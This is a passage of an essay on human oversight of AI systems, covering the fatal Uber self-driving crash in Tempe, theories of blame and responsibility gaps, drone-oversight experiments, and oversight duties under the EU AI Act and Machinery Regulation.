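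Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the driver could take over, but the car didn't alert the driver when the delay began. Vasquez got 0.2 seconds of warning instead of the 1.2 seconds that an alert at the start of the delay would have given her. The software also would not brake hard to make an impact less severe if the braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision.

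The design therefore depended on Vasquez noticing Herzberg without help. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see her and start to respond. But Vasquez was looking towards where she had put her phone, which had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road one lap earlier.

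### What the safety board found about Uber

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, which is the decline in people's monitoring of a machine that rarely fails. The board also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

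Uber had removed two safeguards that might have saved Herzberg. Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second employee, who recorded unusual events and helped watch the road. Uber then gave that job to the driver, which let it run more cars. It had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the car drove itself, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

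Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the company's ban on phones. Half received more training and half lost their jobs. So Uber had good reason to know before the crash that it could not rely on every driver to watch the road.

### Who was prosecuted

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to Yavapai County because its own prosecutors had previously worked with Uber (Yavapai County Attorney, 2019). The Yavapai County Attorney's office found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but referred Vasquez to the police for further investigation (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019, *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*). Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

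Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The safety board had listed failures by the driver, the company and the state, but only the driver faced a criminal charge. The board does not assign legal fault, so its findings do not directly conflict with that outcome.

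### Too much blame or nobody to blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, compares the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its makers as a crumple zone protects the people in the car.

Other philosophers have the opposite worry, that nobody will be answerable. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn can behave in ways neither their makers nor their operators could have predicted, so blaming either would be unfair. He called this a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that none of the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine itself could justly be blamed, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

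If Elish is right, the driver in Tempe would take the blame and the company would escape it. That describes the criminal case well, but Vasquez had more control than Elish's argument allows for. She had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and probably enough time to use them. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. The NTSB's calculation suggests that Vasquez would not have had to if she had been watching. The stronger complaint is that Uber made her attention its main safeguard despite the known risk of complacency, so she deserved some of the blame but not nearly all of it.

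According to the responsibility gap argument, nobody could fairly be blamed, because nobody could have foreseen the car's behaviour. Only the car's changing labels for the pedestrian were close to unforeseeable. People decided to leave pedestrians who cross mid-road out of the system's design, delay the brakes and remove the second employee. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its drivers often met people crossing mid-road and were trained for it. Sceptics argue that ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover nearly all such cases, and the Tempe crash supports them. It also shows that people can identify a company's failures even when no court convicts the company.

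A 2026 conference abstract, *In the loop, out of sync*, reports how the public assigns blame in a similar case. In two experiments, a total of 780 people read about an AI triage system that misclassified a patient, who then died. They blamed the nurse about equally whether the nurse had to approve the system's decisions or only watched and could intervene, but much less when the nurse was out of the loop.

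The second experiment also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions of meaningful human control. When it didn't, participants put more blame on the hospital's IT staff and board, but no less on the nurse. This partly supports Elish, since the system's bad design didn't excuse the person closest to it. But participants also blamed people higher up, which didn't happen in the Arizona prosecutions. The extra blame was modest, as the design accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board.

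### Fewer options and less responsibility

Unlike Vasquez, who could do anything a driver can do, many overseers can choose only from options on a screen. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how the number of options affects them. The 274 participants watched ten videos of a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a failed camera. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose among six actions, such as flying higher or landing. For some participants, a simulated AI had greyed out bad options, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine videos, exactly one action saved the drone, and it was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

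The table shows how much the four groups differed. The test statistic, H, is larger when the groups differ more, and a value above 7.8 is significant.

| Measure | H | Participants with one option |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 128.9 | More accurate |
| Own responsibility for the crash | 98.9 | Felt less responsible |
| Having caused the crash or been able to prevent it | 58.6 | Felt this less |
| Time taken to decide | 28.8 | Decided faster |
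| Having understood or foreseen the crash | 18.6 | Felt this less |

Participants with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in accuracy or felt responsibility. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But removing options improved performance only when no choice was left.

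*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, allows a rough estimate of the accuracy rates. Participants with one option were almost always right. Those with two were right about 48% of the time at first and about 62% by the ninth video, compared with 50% by chance. Those with six improved from about 33% to 61%, compared with 17% by chance. The wrong option in the pair was tempting because the researchers had kept the mistakes that people made most often in a previous study. Even so, a service that installed such a system to benefit from human judgement would have gained very little.

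Participants given one option were formally in the loop because they could approve or reject the action, but rejecting it meant letting the drone crash. They felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful than most other participants did, and both differences grew during the session. Someone who does this job for months may stop paying attention altogether, although an experiment with a median length of 40 minutes can't show that.

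The last video raises a problem for the idea that overseers should feel responsible. Nobody in any group could have prevented that crash, yet participants with two or more options felt more responsible for it than those with one. A company could exploit this by giving its overseers choices that make no difference, so that they blame themselves when something goes wrong. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices.

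### Article 14 as a design for a care robot

The European Union's AI Act sets out what an overseer must be able to do. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The maker can build oversight measures into the machine or specify them for the organisation that will use it. Under Article 26, that organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

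Article 14 then lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Each has consequences for a robot such as EthEl, which decides which refusals of medicine to report to a doctor.

Clause (a) covers understanding the system's capacities and limits and monitoring it for faults. The robot could show the doctor an on-screen warning when an entry means the robot will never report a refusal of that medicine. Monitoring would also require a regular list of the refusals the robot accepted without telling anyone.

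Clause (b) is about remaining aware of automation bias. A maker might try to satisfy it with a warning in the manual, but the experiments on machine advice suggest this would do little. Having nurses judge a refusal before they see the robot's opinion would probably do more, though not enough by itself.

Under clause (c), the overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly. "Medicine refused" could mean that the patient said no, or only that the tablet was still on the tray after five minutes. The message should state which of these the robot observed and how certain it is.

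Clause (d) gives the overseer the power not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A doctor can easily disregard an e-mail, but needs the list of accepted refusals to override the robot's decision not to send one. Some actions can't be reversed, such as giving a patient the wrong tablet, and for those the robot would have to ask first.

Clause (e) requires a way to intervene or to stop the system, such as a stop button, that leaves it in a safe state. On a robot that only carries tablets, the button can cut power to the wheels, but a robot lifting a patient has to lower the patient first. Stopping the medication robot also stops its reminders, so the robot should notify ward staff which doses are still due.

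Uber's car would have largely satisfied the last two clauses. Vasquez could take control at any moment by braking, steering or pushing down a red knob, and her training had covered the system's limits. A regulator can inspect a stop button before a robot goes on sale, but it is much harder to check whether the overseer will be paying attention when the button is needed.

### Which robots the rules cover

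Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, or because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside certification under certain EU product laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for both groups and removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 14.

| System | Main source of oversight rules | Date |
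|---|---|---|
| Software that triages emergency patients or sets priorities for ambulances | Article 14 | 2 December 2027 |
| Care robot that is a medical device and needs outside certification | Article 14 | 2 August 2028 |
| Care or rescue robot that is a machine but not a medical device | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with AI requirements to follow by 2 August 2028 |
| Self-driving car | Vehicle approval law | Set by that law |
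| Robot used only for military purposes | Outside the AI Act | None |

Two similar robots on the same ward could therefore come under different rules. A robot sold for managing a patient's treatment may well be a medical device, while one sold for company and fetching things may be regulated only as a machine. The 2026 amendments clarify that software meant only for assistance or convenience has no safety function. Such software can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone's health, so a maker couldn't necessarily avoid the rules by calling an insulin reminder a convenience.

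Some robots will be exempt from the new requirements for years. A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the rules apply can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The Commission can also limit Article 14 for products such as medical devices, where the laws covering them already provide equivalent protection. It has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

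### The Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation of 2023 is now the main law for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. Machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must stay within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at all times to keep them safe. Where relevant, such a machine must communicate to its operators what it will do and why. It must keep data on its safety decisions for a year, but only so that its maker can show that it complies with the law.

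The Regulation has a separate rule for autonomous mobile machines. Where relevant, they must have a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor an accurate view of the machine and alerts the supervisor to present or imminent danger. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. Uber's car would have failed a rule like this because it did not alert its driver when it recognised an emergency.

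These rules are mainly about preventing injury. Being able to stop a care robot in the corridor doesn't give a supervisor any control over whether it accepts a patient's refusal. The rules could also hinder a rescue. The machine must not operate while the supervisory function is inactive, so a strict reading would make a search robot stop when it lost its connection, even if it had just found someone alive. The words "where relevant" may allow an exception.

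By August 2028, the European Commission must add requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight. The wording of these requirements will determine whether a nurse can overrule a care robot's choices or only halt its movements.

### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks rules of this kind wrongly assume that people can provide the oversight required. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policies expected of overseers with the evidence on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. Requiring oversight can then make matters worse, because it reassures the public about a faulty system and lets its makers and buyers shift responsibility to its operators. His evidence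 came from government software, but the argument closely fits Vasquez's case.

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it requires a design that people can oversee effectively, rather than simply assuming that they can. If trained nurses can't catch a robot's mistakes, the maker has arguably broken the law. Sterz and colleagues, whose work Faas and colleagues cite, similarly argue that pseudo-choices should not count as oversight under the Act. This shifts responsibility from the nurse to the maker, as Elish's argument calls for. But Article 14 doesn't specify how many mistakes an overseer has to catch, and the technical standards that might have helped are late.

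Another reply is that employers can often fix the causes of poor oversight. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and began monitoring drivers' attention. It also stopped delaying the brakes and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The NTSB approved of these changes but wrote only that the new supervision "begins to address" the earlier failings. Several of the most useful changes made the car safer without asking more of the driver, which supports Green as much as his critics.

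Green wants institutions to justify using an algorithm, to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and to open both to public review before anyone relies on the algorithm. A hospital could apply this to a care robot by testing whether its nurses catch deliberately wrong proposals from the robot. If the nurses missed most of them, managers who used the robot anyway would find it hard to blame the nurse on duty for the next mistake.
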